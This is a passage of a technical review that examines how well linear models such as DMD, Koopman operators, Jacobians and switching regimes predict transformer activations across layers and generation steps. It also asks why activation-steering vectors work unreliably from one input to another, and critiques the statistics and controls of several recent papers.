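- A has a full set of eigenvectors, and they are not too close to being linearly dependent.

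Identifying the individual eigenvectors also requires the eigenvalues to be well separated.

The theorem covers a change of basis, such as replacing two observables with their sum and difference, but not a switch to observables that span a different space. Two researchers whose observables differ in this second way can get different eigenvalues, even if each recovers their own perfectly.

The first two assumptions also fail in practice. The errors of 0.15 to 0.30 show that the observables do not close, and Dhor and Chen note that more data does not remove the resulting bias. Each layer also computes its attention output partly from the activation itself, and in all three models some direction of that output correlated strongly with the observables (0.82 to 0.96). When Dhor and Chen removed the predictable part before fitting, the eigenvalues moved by five to nine times the sampling noise.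 A steering push changes the token's query and therefore what it attends to, so a model that holds u fixed leaves out that part of the effect.

To test the theorem, they fitted matrices to two separate sets of texts and compared the eigenvalues. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the largest mismatch shrank at almost exactly the predicted rate, but the typical mismatch shrank more slowly. In GPT-2 small, quadrupling the data reduced the mismatch by only about a third. The eigenvalues are therefore reproducible to a useful degree for a fixed list of observables.

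Steering also needs directions. Dhor and Chen define a Koopman circuit as an eigenvalue of A together with its left and right eigenvectors and the projection onto that mode. They looked for such circuits in a well-studied behaviour of GPT-2 small, where the model should prefer "Ann" to "Tom" after a sentence like "When Ann and Tom left, Tom handed the keys to". Removing the eight most relevant modes at layer 9 reduced this preference by 25%. Removing eight principal components reduced it by 60%, and removing random directions never reduced it by more than 7%.

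The choice of modes was also unstable. When Dhor and Chen selected the 16 most relevant modes using different samples of text, the resulting subspaces scored only 0.29 for agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore obtain reliable eigenvalues without finding a reliable direction for steering.

Principal components were much better than Koopman modes at predicting the activation one layer ahead, but they lost most of this advantage for predictions nine layers ahead. The directions with the most variance at the edited layer are therefore not necessarily the ones to track when an edit's effect has to travel through many layers.

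### How a layer responds to a push

A linear description can be exact for one input and still mispredict what happens when the input changes. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, writes every operation in a transformer as A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Freezing these matrices at their values for one text turns the network into a linear map. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, this map reproduces the network's output for that text with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

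A simple normalisation step divides a vector by its length. The input (3, 4) has length 5, so the output is (0.6, 0.8), and the map frozen at that input multiplies by 0.2. If the input doubles, the frozen map predicts (1.2, 1.6), but the real output stays at (0.6, 0.8). For any two nonzero vectors, some matrix takes the first to the second, so an exact match for one input is not evidence that the network is nearly linear. Golden mainly uses the maps to study how a network arrives at a particular prediction, and the maps are exact for that purpose. Golden also used them to insert concepts into unrelated text, but their accuracy on the original input does not predict how well that will work.

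If we add a small vector v to the activation h, the layer's output changes by approximately J(h)v, where J(h) is the layer's Jacobian at h. A fixed steering vector will have a similar effect everywhere if the Jacobians at different activations map it to similar vectors.

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, each for the last token of a different prompt, and compared them in pairs. For each Jacobian, they took the few output directions with the largest singular values, which are the directions in which the layer responds most strongly. Their similarity score measures how well these directions overlap, weighted by strength, and ranges from 0 to 1. They used only a few directions because comparing all of them would hide the differences.

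The similarity between Jacobians for arbitrary prompts reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was weaker in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, clouds, it was more consistent, but was around 0.5 in the middle layers. Three other models gave similar results. Jacobians were more similar for prompts of the same kind, such as computer code, than for prompts of different kinds, such as code and Japanese text. Skifstad and colleagues conclude that one set of Jacobians per layer can be used for many inputs, and they base their steering controller on this.

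This is nearly the opposite of Kayal and Dashti's profile, in which the middle layers look the most linear. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. R² is high where a layer changes the activation little relative to the activation's length, regardless of how the layer would respond to a perturbation.

Suppose an activation is (100, g, p), where g is 1 in one kind of text and −1 in another, and p is always 0.5. The layer keeps the first two numbers and replaces p with g·p. On ordinary text, the next p is always 0.5g, so a matrix can predict every activation perfectly. Even the identity baseline has an R² above 0.999, because the 100 accounts for nearly all of the activation's length. If we add 1 to p, the next p rises by 1 in the first kind of text and falls by 1 in the second. The fitted matrix predicts no change in either case, because p never varied in the data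 and so got no weight.

Steering depends on how the model responds when its activations are changed, so the Jacobians are the better guide. But the score that Skifstad and colleagues use compares only the directions of the Jacobians' outputs and ignores which inputs produce them. If one Jacobian sends (a, b) to (a, 0) and another sends it to (−a, 0), their similarity is 1 because their outputs lie along the same line with the same strength, even though every input has opposite effects under the two. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that a steering vector will have the same effect in different contexts, or even an effect of the same sign. A score of 0.5 is more informative. Identical Jacobians would always score 1, so a score of 0.5 shows that the Jacobians differ.

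A more direct test would compare J(h)v across many prompts, where v is the steering vector and J(h) is the product of the Jacobians of all the layers above the edit. It should also include realistic steering strengths, since a Jacobian is accurate only for small displacements. Skifstad and colleagues assume in their error analysis that the remaining error is at most proportional to the square of the displacement, so doubling the displacement could quadruple the error. They also found larger errors when they linearised around one kind of text and tested on another.

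The low similarity in the middle of the network is the most worrying of these measurements for steering. Researchers usually add steering vectors there, so the vectors pass through the layers whose strongest responses vary most from prompt to prompt.

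## How well do linear models predict activations from one generation step to the next?

Activations are harder to predict from one generation step to the next than from one layer to the next, because tokens are sampled randomly and the state given to the linear model is incomplete. Most researchers who fit linear models across generation steps treat a whole sentence as one step and record the activation at its end.

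### One matrix for every sentence

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, collected about 9,800 step-by-step answers from eight open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The questions tested arithmetic, common sense and factual knowledge. At the end of each sentence they recorded the last layer's activation, which gave about 40,000 transitions. They then fitted

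h(t+1) ≈ A h(t) + c

by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large entries in A. The fit had an R² of about 0.51, so one matrix accounts for roughly half of the variation in the next sentence's activation.

How impressive this is depends on the identity baseline, which they do not report. A simple case shows how high it could be. Suppose a single number x has variance 1 and follows

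x(t+1) = a x(t) + noise

with just enough noise to keep the variance at 1. The best linear prediction of the next value is a·x(t), and its R² is a². An R² of 0.51 requires a = 0.71. The identity baseline then has a mean squared error of 2(1 − a) = 0.57, which is an R² of 0.43. In this system, a fitted model with an R² of 0.51 would remove only 14% of the baseline's error.

Carson and Reisizadeh's closest equivalent to the identity baseline predicts the next activation by adding one of four constant vectors to the current one, and it had an R² of 0.35. The identity baseline is the special case in which all four vectors are zero, so its R² is probably no higher. If so, the matrix removes at least a quarter of the baseline's error, a modest improvement.

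Their choice of data also makes the baseline look worse. To reduce what they call jitter, they removed every transition in which the activation moved by 10 or less in normalised units, which are the transitions where "no change" is the best guess. Someone using the model during generation can't remove these transitions, because nobody knows in advance how far the next sentence will move the activation. The remaining data contain only about four transitions per answer, too few to show much about how activations develop over a long text.

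### Four matrices instead of one

The errors of the single matrix formed several clusters. Carson and Reisizadeh took these as signs of distinct phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, putting an answer together or getting stuck in a loop. They therefore fitted a switching linear model:

h(t+1) = h(t) + V (M_z Vᵀ h(t) + b_z) + noise

V holds 40 principal directions, which cover about half of the variance. The regime z takes one of four values, each with its own matrix M_z and constant b_z, and a table of probabilities says how often each regime follows each other one. They give the R² on held-out answers as 0.68 in the text, but as 0.74 in a table that compares the model with simpler versions:

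| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| One matrix, all dimensions | 0.51 |
| One matrix, 40 dimensions | 0.58 |
| Four regimes, all dimensions | 0.60 |
| Four regimes, 40 dimensions, constants only | 0.35 |
| Four regimes, 40 dimensions | 0.74 |

Comparing 0.58 with 0.74 isolates the effect of switching, because both models use the same 40 dimensions. The text instead compares 0.51 with 0.68, a difference that also includes the benefit of dropping the other dimensions.

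Some of that gain may come from using later activations. The matrix used for each prediction depends on which regime applies. The main text defines the regime probabilities using only the activations up to the present one. But it computes them with the forward-backward algorithm, which normally also uses later activations, and the formulas in the appendix condition on the whole answer. If the reported scores used probabilities conditioned on the whole answer, the activation being predicted helped determine which matrix was used to predict it.

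Assigning regimes after seeing the outcome can raise R² substantially even when there are no regimes. In the one-number system above, with normally distributed noise, labeling each step "up" or "down" by the sign of its noise and fitting a separate constant for each label raises R² from 0.51 to 0.82. Yet a single rule produced all the data, and nobody could have known the labels beforehand. Four labels would usually raise R² much less in 40 dimensions, unless most of the error lay along a few directions. One could rule this problem out by estimating the regime from past activations only, using the table of probabilities to guess the next regime, and then scoring the resulting activation prediction.

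Another possibility is that some clusters correspond to models or benchmarks rather than phases of reasoning. The eight models' activations range in length from 2,048 numbers in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest, so no single matrix can act on all of them directly. The paper doesn't explain how it combined the models, but pooling their errors could have produced such clusters.

### Does the fit carry over to other models?

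Carson and Reisizadeh also fitted switching models to one language model and one benchmark at a time, and tested them elsewhere. The model fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, gave these results:

| Tested on | R² |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-70B, StrategyQA (multi-step factual questions) | 0.65 |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonsenseQA | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.48 |
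| Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 0.40 |
| Phi-3-medium, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.28 |

The modest drop between benchmarks is encouraging for steering because an engineer could fit a model on one kind of question and use it on another. In Carson and Reisizadeh's full results, transfers between model families scored 0.28 to 0.48.

It is surprising that the transfers between families worked at all. The tenth coordinate of a Llama activation has no particular relation to the tenth coordinate of a Mistral activation, and the same is true of their principal directions. Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, point out that merely reordering the coordinates can ruin a fitted Koopman model's predictions. However, an activation's tendency to stay roughly where it was does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The transfer scores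 are close to the constants-only model's 0.35, so they may mostly reflect this tendency rather than shared dynamics.

### How fast could a forecast fade?

A steering edit usually has to last for more than one sentence. In the one-number system, the best forecast k steps ahead is aᵏx, and its R² is a²ᵏ. A push to x fades more slowly, because each step multiplies it by a and not by a². With a² = 0.51:

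| Steps ahead | R² of the forecast | Share of a push that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 26% |

After four sentences, the forecast would be hardly better than predicting the average. This is an illustration, not a measurement of any language model.

Real activations could have the same one-step score and behave very differently. Suppose half of the variance comes from something fixed for the whole text, such as its topic, and the other half is new noise in every sentence. A model that predicts the fixed part has an R² of 0.5 whether it predicts one sentence ahead or fifty. A one-step R² therefore doesn't determine how far ahead a model can predict, and finding that out requires measuring the rollout error.

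Carson and Reisizadeh ran their model forward, but they mainly compared overall statistics. The simulated answers had realistic jump sizes, correlations over time and shares of each regime. A simulation can match all of these without predicting any particular answer.

One experiment comes closer to a long forecast. Researchers gave Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B prompts about twelve kinds of misinformation, and inserted misleading prompts at set points in some conversations. After each of about 50 sentences, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and converted its answer probabilities into a belief score from 0 to 1. Most scores ended near 0 or 1. A switching model with three regimes correctly predicted which side the score would end on in 88% of cases for Llama and 85% for Gemma, compared with 55% and 52% for a model with a single matrix.

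A switching model suits a slow quantity with two stable values well, and many behaviours people want to steer, such as refusal, may be of this kind. However, the misleading prompts themselves pushed the scores towards 1, and the paper doesn't report how well the presence of these prompts alone predicts the outcome. To simulate the prompts, Carson and Reisizadeh also added a displacement estimated from real poisoned conversations, so the fitted dynamics only had to predict what happened after this displacement.

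### What these fits imply about a push

Suppose we add a vector orthogonal to the 40 directions in V. The switching model copies everything outside those directions from h(t) to h(t+1), so it predicts that the added vector will persist indefinitely. The matrices that Kayal and Dashti fitted across layers predict that a vector added outside their subspace will vanish after one layer. Both predictions follow from how the modeller treats the dimensions left out of the fit, not from measurements.

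Using the last layer causes a more basic problem. Its activation feeds into no later layer and adds no keys or values to the attention cache, so a push there can affect the next sentence only by changing the token sampled at that moment. If the token stays the same, so does the rest of the text, but the fitted matrix A predicts that a push v shifts the next activation by Av. The matrix can still predict activations well on ordinary text, because successive activations depend on the same earlier text, just as the scores in the earlier example depended on a cached politeness level.

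A middle layer would be better for steering because changing activations there also changes the cache, but part of the correlation between sentences would still come from their shared context.

### Base and reasoning models compared

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of switching models so far. It compares four base models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further to reason step by step. The researchers recorded one activation per sentence at selected middle and final layers, on three mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark.

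They used a small neural network, CEBRA, instead of principal components to reduce each activation to fewer dimensions. They trained it to give similar outputs for neighbouring sentences of the same answer and different outputs for distant ones, then fitted a switching linear model to the outputs. The accuracy figures are for these outputs, not the activations, and the training favours outputs that change slowly. We therefore can't compare the figures directly with Carson and Reisizadeh's.

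Harrasse and colleagues compared switching models with a single matrix in three model families and on two mathematics benchmarks. At the middle layers, the switching models had an R² between 0.24 and 0.65. Adding regimes raised R² by 0.035 to 0.116, a consistent but small gain, well below the 0.16 that Carson and Reisizadeh found.

The paper's main claim, that reasoning training makes the dynamics richer, is based on how the regimes follow one another. In all four families, the reasoning version's transitions were further from random switching than the base version's. On arithmetic problems that both versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen solved, the reasoning version stayed in one regime for an average of 8.7 sentences, compared with 2.9 for the base version.

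In all six comparisons, the switching model predicted the base version's activations better than the reasoning version's, and adding regimes improved the predictions more for the base version. Reasoning models may have more orderly regimes, but in this encoding their next activation is harder to predict with linear rules. That matters because developers increasingly want to steer models that reason at length.

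### Are the regimes real?

Harrasse and colleagues also infer their regimes from the whole answer, so hindsight is again a concern. Two of their controls bear on it.

In the first control, they shuffled the sentences of each answer before fitting. The switching model lost its advantage over a single matrix and became worse by 0.05 to 0.44, so hindsight alone evidently doesn't guarantee a gain. The result also shows that the gain depends at least partly on the order of the activations. But any system with continuity over time loses its structure when shuffled, even one that follows a single linear rule, so the control doesn't show that there are several regimes.

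A more direct check, similar to Quemy's control for layers, would fit a single matrix, use it to simulate answers with realistic noise, and then fit a switching model to them. Any gain from the switching model on the simulated answers must be spurious, because a single matrix produced them. Only a larger gain on the real answers would be evidence for regimes.

The second control, which they call a state swap, keeps the fitted matrices and shuffles the regime labels, so the wrong matrix often predicts the next step. R² dropped substantially in every model and benchmark, and more in later layers. They take this to mean that the regimes are distinct, but the same drop would occur if the regimes were only labels assigned in hindsight. In the example with "up" and "down" labels, shuffling the labels lowers R² from 0.82 to 0.20, although the system has only one rule.

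Although Harrasse and colleagues describe the state swap as a causal intervention, it changes nothing in the language model. Their main results involve quite different kinds of change:

| Result | What the researchers changed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from adding regimes | The fitted model | Prediction |
| Shuffled sentences | The order of recorded activations | Prediction |
| State swap | The regime labels | Prediction |
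| Transplantation | The language model's activations during generation | Intervention |
| Prefix pruning | Which partial answers the language model continues | Selection among texts |

### Transplanting dynamics into a base model

In the transplantation experiment, they tried to make a base model follow the dynamics of its reasoning version:

1. Every 20 tokens, encode the base model's activation with the network trained on the reasoning model.
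2. Find the regime whose average is closest, and look up which regime most often comes next in the reasoning model.
3. Predict the next encoded activation twice, once with the usual probabilities for the next regime and once with much more weight on the most likely one.
4. Translate the difference between the two predictions into a direction in activation space, and push the activation that way.

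This method can run during generation because step 2 uses only the current activation. The researchers tested it on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, and allowed eight more attempts with the pushes. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen solved 60% of these arithmetic problems at least once, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama solved 46%. On the other benchmarks, the models solved between 22% and 33% of these problems.

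They compare these figures with a baseline that is zero only because of how they chose the problems. Suppose the base model solves a certain problem in 10% of attempts. It will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, and eight new attempts will include at least one correct answer 57% of the time, even without steering. The experiment needed a second set of unsteered attempts on the same problems, and a set with random pushes of the same size as the steering. Without them, the results are weak evidence that steering helped at all.

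Even if steering did help, the fitted dynamics may have contributed little. The reasoning models stay in the same regime about 80% of the time, so the most likely next regime is usually the current one, and the method mostly pushes the model to stay in it. The size of the push doesn't come from the dynamics either, because the formula sets it to 8 for any activation longer than 10, regardless of the difference between the two predictions.

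The pushes also went into the last layer. If they change only that layer's output, they can affect later text only through the one token sampled at that moment, once every 20 tokens. Changing a few tokens can redirect a chain of reasoning, for example by making the model write "Wait" and check its work, but it can't test whether the fitted matrices correctly predict how a push to the activations spreads to later sentences.

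### Choosing between partial answers

PrefixGuard, Harrasse and colleagues' more practical method, selects among answers without changing the activations. It generates four partial answers, each up to a quarter of the allowed length, and gives lower scores to those that spent much of their time in regimes that often led to wrong answers. It then continues the highest-scoring one, adds some new attempts, and picks a final answer with a second scoring rule.

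Self-consistency takes the most common final answer among several attempts. PrefixGuard was more accurate than self-consistency in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 4.5 percentage points on average over all 12. The largest gain was from 87.5% to 100%. The exception was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen on general-knowledge questions, where PrefixGuard was about two percentage points less accurate.

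Each combination had only 18 to 50 problems, and most of the gains were no larger than the reported standard deviations. Even so, 11 wins out of 12 would be rare if the method made no difference. These wins are the paper's best evidence that the regimes are useful for something. However, the method would work just as well if the matrices predicted the next activation poorly, as long as time spent in certain regimes still correlated with wrong answers.

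### Telling texts apart with DMD

Several other methods fit DMD models across tokens instead of sentences. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) uses them to detect unsafe answers. The method runs the finished text through a separate embedding model, so it doesn't use the activations of the model that wrote the text. The embedding model gives one vector per token, and the method keeps the 500 directions with the most variance. It then adds polynomial observables and uses extended DMD to fit one matrix to safe answers and another to unsafe ones. It classifies a new answer as unsafe if the unsafe matrix predicts its token vectors sufficiently better than the safe one. A second pair of matrices classifies the prompt in the same way.

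Akrout and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe answers that the method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On Aegis, a collection of annotated conversations, the method's best score was 77.0, compared with 86.8 for a language model trained for the task. On a second collection, BeaverTails, its best score was 86.7 for answers of at least 150 tokens, close to the 87.3 of a trained moderation model. But judging from the published accuracy and recall, about two thirds of those long answers were unsafe, so a rule that calls every answer unsafe would score about 81.

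Good classification here is not evidence that the linear models capture the dynamics accurately. The paper reports only the difference between the two models' prediction errors, not the errors themselves. It also has no control with shuffled tokens, so the difference might not depend on token order. Suppose the vectors in safe texts scatter closely around (1, 0) and those in unsafe texts around (0, 1), with no relation between one token and the next. Least squares then gives a safe matrix that maps (1, 0) to nearly itself and (0, 1) to zero, and an unsafe matrix that does the reverse. Comparing the two matrices' errors separates the classes almost perfectly, even though there are no dynamics to learn.

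Akrout and Wilson show in their theoretical paper on the same method that order can matter. Two systems could each shrink a point towards the origin and rotate it a little at each step, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise, with the same random noise. Over time, both would produce the same cloud of points, so an observer could tell which system produced them only by looking at successive points.

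Their main theorem assumes that the observables in each class follow a stable linear rule with normally distributed noise. The probability of confusing the classes then falls exponentially with the number of tokens. The rate depends on the average of

‖P (A₁ − A₂) z‖²

relative to the noise, where A₁ and A₂ are the two matrices and P selects the original coordinates from the lifted vector z. This quantity measures how differently the two matrices predict the next token. It can be large enough for reliable classification even if both predict badly.

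For example, suppose a number changes by x(t+1) = 0.1 x(t) + noise in one class and by x(t+1) = −0.1 x(t) + noise in the other. Each rule explains 1% of the variance of the next value, too little for a useful forecast. But over 400 tokens, picking the rule with the smaller total squared error identifies the right class about 98% of the time, because the weak signal accumulates while the noise largely averages out. An engineer choosing a steering edit for one particular answer doesn't benefit from this averaging.

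Akrout and Wilson tested the theory on a dataset of correct and hallucinated answers. The separation between the classes grew roughly with the square root of the text's length, as the theorem predicts. Evidence from word choice alone would accumulate at the same rate, so this result doesn't confirm that the method relies on dynamics.

### Finding important words

In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) use DMD to find the words in a text that matter most to a language model's classification. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to classify product reviews, hateful posts and fake news. While a model processed a text, they recorded the MLP output of one layer at every token and subtracted the output for an empty prompt. They then fitted a matrix to the sequence and kept its five most prominent modes. A word ranks high if it moves the recorded vector strongly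 along those modes.

This use of DMD doesn't directly test prediction during generation, because the next token comes from the text rather than the model, and the MLP output is only one part of the residual stream. Each fit uses a single text of at most about 100 tokens, with vectors of several thousand numbers, so even a perfect fit wouldn't be evidence of linear dynamics. Joshi and colleagues don't report prediction errors in their main results.

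As a reference, they asked GPT-4.1 to list the important words in each text. For positive reviews read by the 3-billion-parameter Llama, DMD found 76% of the listed words, and principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores word order when it chooses its directions, found 73%. The gap was usually as small in the other comparisons, with DMD slightly ahead in most. They also deleted each method's top-ranked words and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. On hateful posts, accuracy fell more with PCA's words deleted than with DMD's in all three models. In Llama, it fell 57 percentage points with PCA's words deleted and 46 with DMD's. If PCA does about as well as DMD, fitting the dynamics adds little beyond finding the directions of greatest variance.

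ReLaX uses the spectra of fitted Koopman operators as a training signal for language models. The spectrum only has to differ reliably between behaviour the developers want and behaviour they want to discourage, so this use doesn't require accurate forecasts either.

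## Why does the same steering vector work on some inputs and fail on others?

Reliability studies add the same steering vector on many inputs and measure how the language model responds. A linear model can classify texts without predicting that response. In an early and influential study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors for 40 behaviours and measured the effect on each test question. Earlier work had mostly reported averages.

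### Effects that vary and reverse

Every question had two possible answers, one of which matched the behaviour. Tan and colleagues took the model's logit (its score before the softmax) for the matching answer and subtracted the logit for the other one. They added the vector at the prompt's last token, using seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the logit differences. The slope of this line, which they call steerability, is the change in the logit difference per unit of strength.

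In both models tested, the slope varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. For several behaviours, it was negative on almost half of the questions, meaning the vector made the answer matching the behaviour less likely. Behaviours that were hard to steer in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat also tended to be hard to steer in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 Chat, so the problem is not specific to one model.

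Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the answer matching the target behavior was labeled A, and others when it was labeled B. This happened even though the researchers had balanced the letters in the example texts, which should have cancelled any preference for one letter out of the vector. The answer format explained much of the variance between questions in some datasets, but in others most of the variance remained unexplained.

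This experiment is a good test of linear dynamics across layers. The vector changes only the last token's activations, the model doesn't sample any tokens, and the logit difference is a linear function of the last activation, apart from the final normalisation. If the vector had the same effect in every context, it would change logit(A) − logit(B) by the same amount in every question. Suppose that amount is +1:

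| Matching answer | Change in logit(A) − logit(B) | Change towards the matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 |

If a steering vector only pushed the model towards one letter, and the intended answer were A as often as B, the average effect would be zero and half of the questions would move the wrong way. Some of the least steerable datasets show this pattern, with two clusters of slopes, one of them negative, so the vector may be pushing towards one letter on those datasets.

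For the most steerable behaviours, however, the slopes formed a single cluster around a clearly positive value. Those vectors must usually have raised option A where A matched the behaviour and option B where B did. The same vector therefore moved the same linear readout in opposite directions in different contexts, which no model of the form A z + B u can reproduce. In this format, successful steering contradicts the prediction of equal effects.

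Adding the steering vector plausibly changes what the last token attends to, and attention then copies the letter of the option that fits. If so, the effect would depend on a product of the vector and the context, like the term 2αx₁ in the earlier two-variable system.

### Three causes that look alike

Researchers have proposed several explanations for unreliable steering, which fall under three causes:

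| Cause | What goes wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is not encoded along one direction | Different inputs need pushes in different directions | A curved path, or several vectors |
| The vector is badly estimated | The push is weak or also moves other concepts | More or better example texts |
| The response depends on the state | The same push changes the output differently | Observing the activation before choosing the edit |

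Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction moves every day forward by one. Moving from Monday to Tuesday takes a different vector than moving from Thursday to Friday.

Of these causes, only a response that depends on the state concerns dynamics, but the causes can occur together. For example, if a model encodes a concept along a curve and later layers convert it into a logit, the effect of adding the same steering vector will also depend on where the activation lies on the curve.

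A badly estimated vector can cause reversals even if the dynamics are linear. For example, a vector that mainly pushes the model towards answering A steers it the wrong way on every question whose matching answer is B. But under linear dynamics, the same vector can't raise A relative to B on some questions and lower it on others.

### Do the example texts agree on a direction?

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of these failures in the example texts used to build the vectors. The study used 36 of the same datasets and the same Llama 2 model, with 250 pairs of texts for each vector and 500 test questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

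Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets could be steered reliably. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. It would be 1 if every difference pointed the same way. The other is how far apart the matching and non-matching activations lie along the steering direction, relative to their spread. Datasets that scored higher on either measure had larger average effects and fewer reversals.

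The differences were far from perfectly aligned, even in the best datasets. The steering vector is their average, and averaging cancels the parts that disagree, so a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector in the best datasets and more than four times as long in the worst. Dividing the vector's length by the average length of the differences gives their average cosine similarity with the vector, weighted by length. This was about 0.5 in the best datasets and below 0.25 in the worst.

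Braun concludes that a constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. Low agreement may have a simpler explanation. The two texts in a pair end in different letters, so each difference also contains a letter component, whose sign depends on whether A or B matches. Suppose the behaviour component is identical in every pair, and the letter component is perpendicular to it and four times as long. The cosine similarity is then 1/√17, or 0.24, even though the behaviour has a consistent direction. Low agreement may therefore mean that the behaviour is faint in the example texts.

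Comparing a straight push with a curved one tests more directly whether a concept lies along one direction. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), a curved path outperformed a straight one on three of four behaviours in two small models. This is some evidence that straight directions are too simple. But a method that adapts its direction to the current activation would also do better if the response to a push depended on the state.

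Braun's other experiments make sampling error an unlikely explanation. For most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. Rewriting the example texts didn't help. Braun tried seven formats, some with instructions or worked examples, which produced vectors with pairwise similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. With every format, steering still had the opposite of its intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions, and the same datasets tended to be hard to steer.

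However, the questions that went wrong often differed between formats. For some pairs of formats, the effects on individual questions were even negatively correlated. This suggests that failure depends on the combination of vector and input, as we would expect if the response depended on the state. But two vectors that pushed towards different letters would produce the same pattern even if each had a constant effect.

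Directional agreement also can't explain why two questions in the same dataset respond differently to steering, because they share one vector and one agreement score. Reading a concept accurately doesn't guarantee that one can steer it. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), a linear probe predicted an agent's risk calibration with an R² of 0.80 and its deference with an R² of 0.74, but steering succeeded only for deference.

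### Is the concept aligned with the model's output?

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) uses the logit lens to predict whether steering will work. The lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation, which gives every token a score at each layer. Linear accessibility, A_lin, is the share of a concept's prompts for which the correct token, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of", scores highest. Computing it requires no training.

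Billa tested 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, in five models. A concept's highest A_lin across layers predicted how much steering could raise the probability of the target token, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Among concepts with A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

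Whether steering worked depended heavily on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, adding a London-to-Paris vector at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris", while adding it at layer 13 changed nothing. A trained linear probe did not help choose the layer, because it classified the prompts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect.

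These results support the linear account near the output, where the added vector passes through few further layers. Billa attributes them to the unembedding matrix turning the vector directly into a change in logits, much as in Park and colleagues' derivation for the last layer.

Low accessibility at an earlier layer is harder to interpret because the logit lens can miss a concept that is encoded linearly. A later linear layer could rotate the concept into an output direction, as in the earlier 2-by-2 example, where a push affected the score only after one step. Billa takes the encoding to be nonlinear if a small neural network can recover the correct token at that earlier layer and the logit lens can't, but a linear encoding could produce the same result.

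Billa also measures perturbation sensitivity, λ. The method adds a random vector with 1% of the activation's length, runs the remaining layers, and divides the size of the change in the logits by the size of the vector. λ is the average of this ratio over ten random vectors.

To classify failures, Billa took the prompts where the target was still not the most probable token after steering. An algorithm grouped them by five measurements at the layer with the highest A_lin. The shares are ranges over three groups of concepts:

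| Failure type | Share of failures | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation points away from the steering vector |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | Same features as successes; the correct token ranks second to fifth |
| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | High λ; the activation is far from the average |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Very low λ; little of the activation lies along the steering vector |

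Billa attributes the wrong-direction failures to the model not encoding the concept for those prompts. In a linear model, they could also happen because those prompts start further from the target, so the same push leaves them short of it. In failures that look like successes, the push may have been only slightly too weak. These two types make up more than 60% of failures, and neither requires the effect of the push to depend on the model's state.

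Only the chaotic type suggests a state-dependent response, and λ is weak evidence for one. A layer that multiplies every activation by 1,000 has a very high λ but is perfectly predictable. Detecting a state-dependent response would require comparing the effects of the same push on different inputs. Steering was weaker in layers with higher λ (a rank correlation of −0.71), but λ and steering strength both also change with depth, which may explain part of the correlation.

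The change in probability is also a poor measure of whether a vector affects different inputs equally. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.01 only to 0.03.

### Is the effect proportional to the strength?

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the best evidence that steering's effect is proportional to its strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear fit of the response against steering strength had an R² of at least 0.90 for all five moral foundations, including authority and loyalty.

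But an R² of 0.90 is a lenient standard for linearity. If the effect were the square of the steering strength, a straight line would fit it with an R² of 0.94 over strengths from 0 to 1, even though doubling the strength would quadruple the effect. The average effect can also be linear when the slopes for individual inputs are very different.

Other studies find a clearly nonlinear relationship between steering strength and effect. The fits in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reject a proportional response. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), trait expression rose at low strengths and then fell as strength increased, while the text became steadily less coherent.

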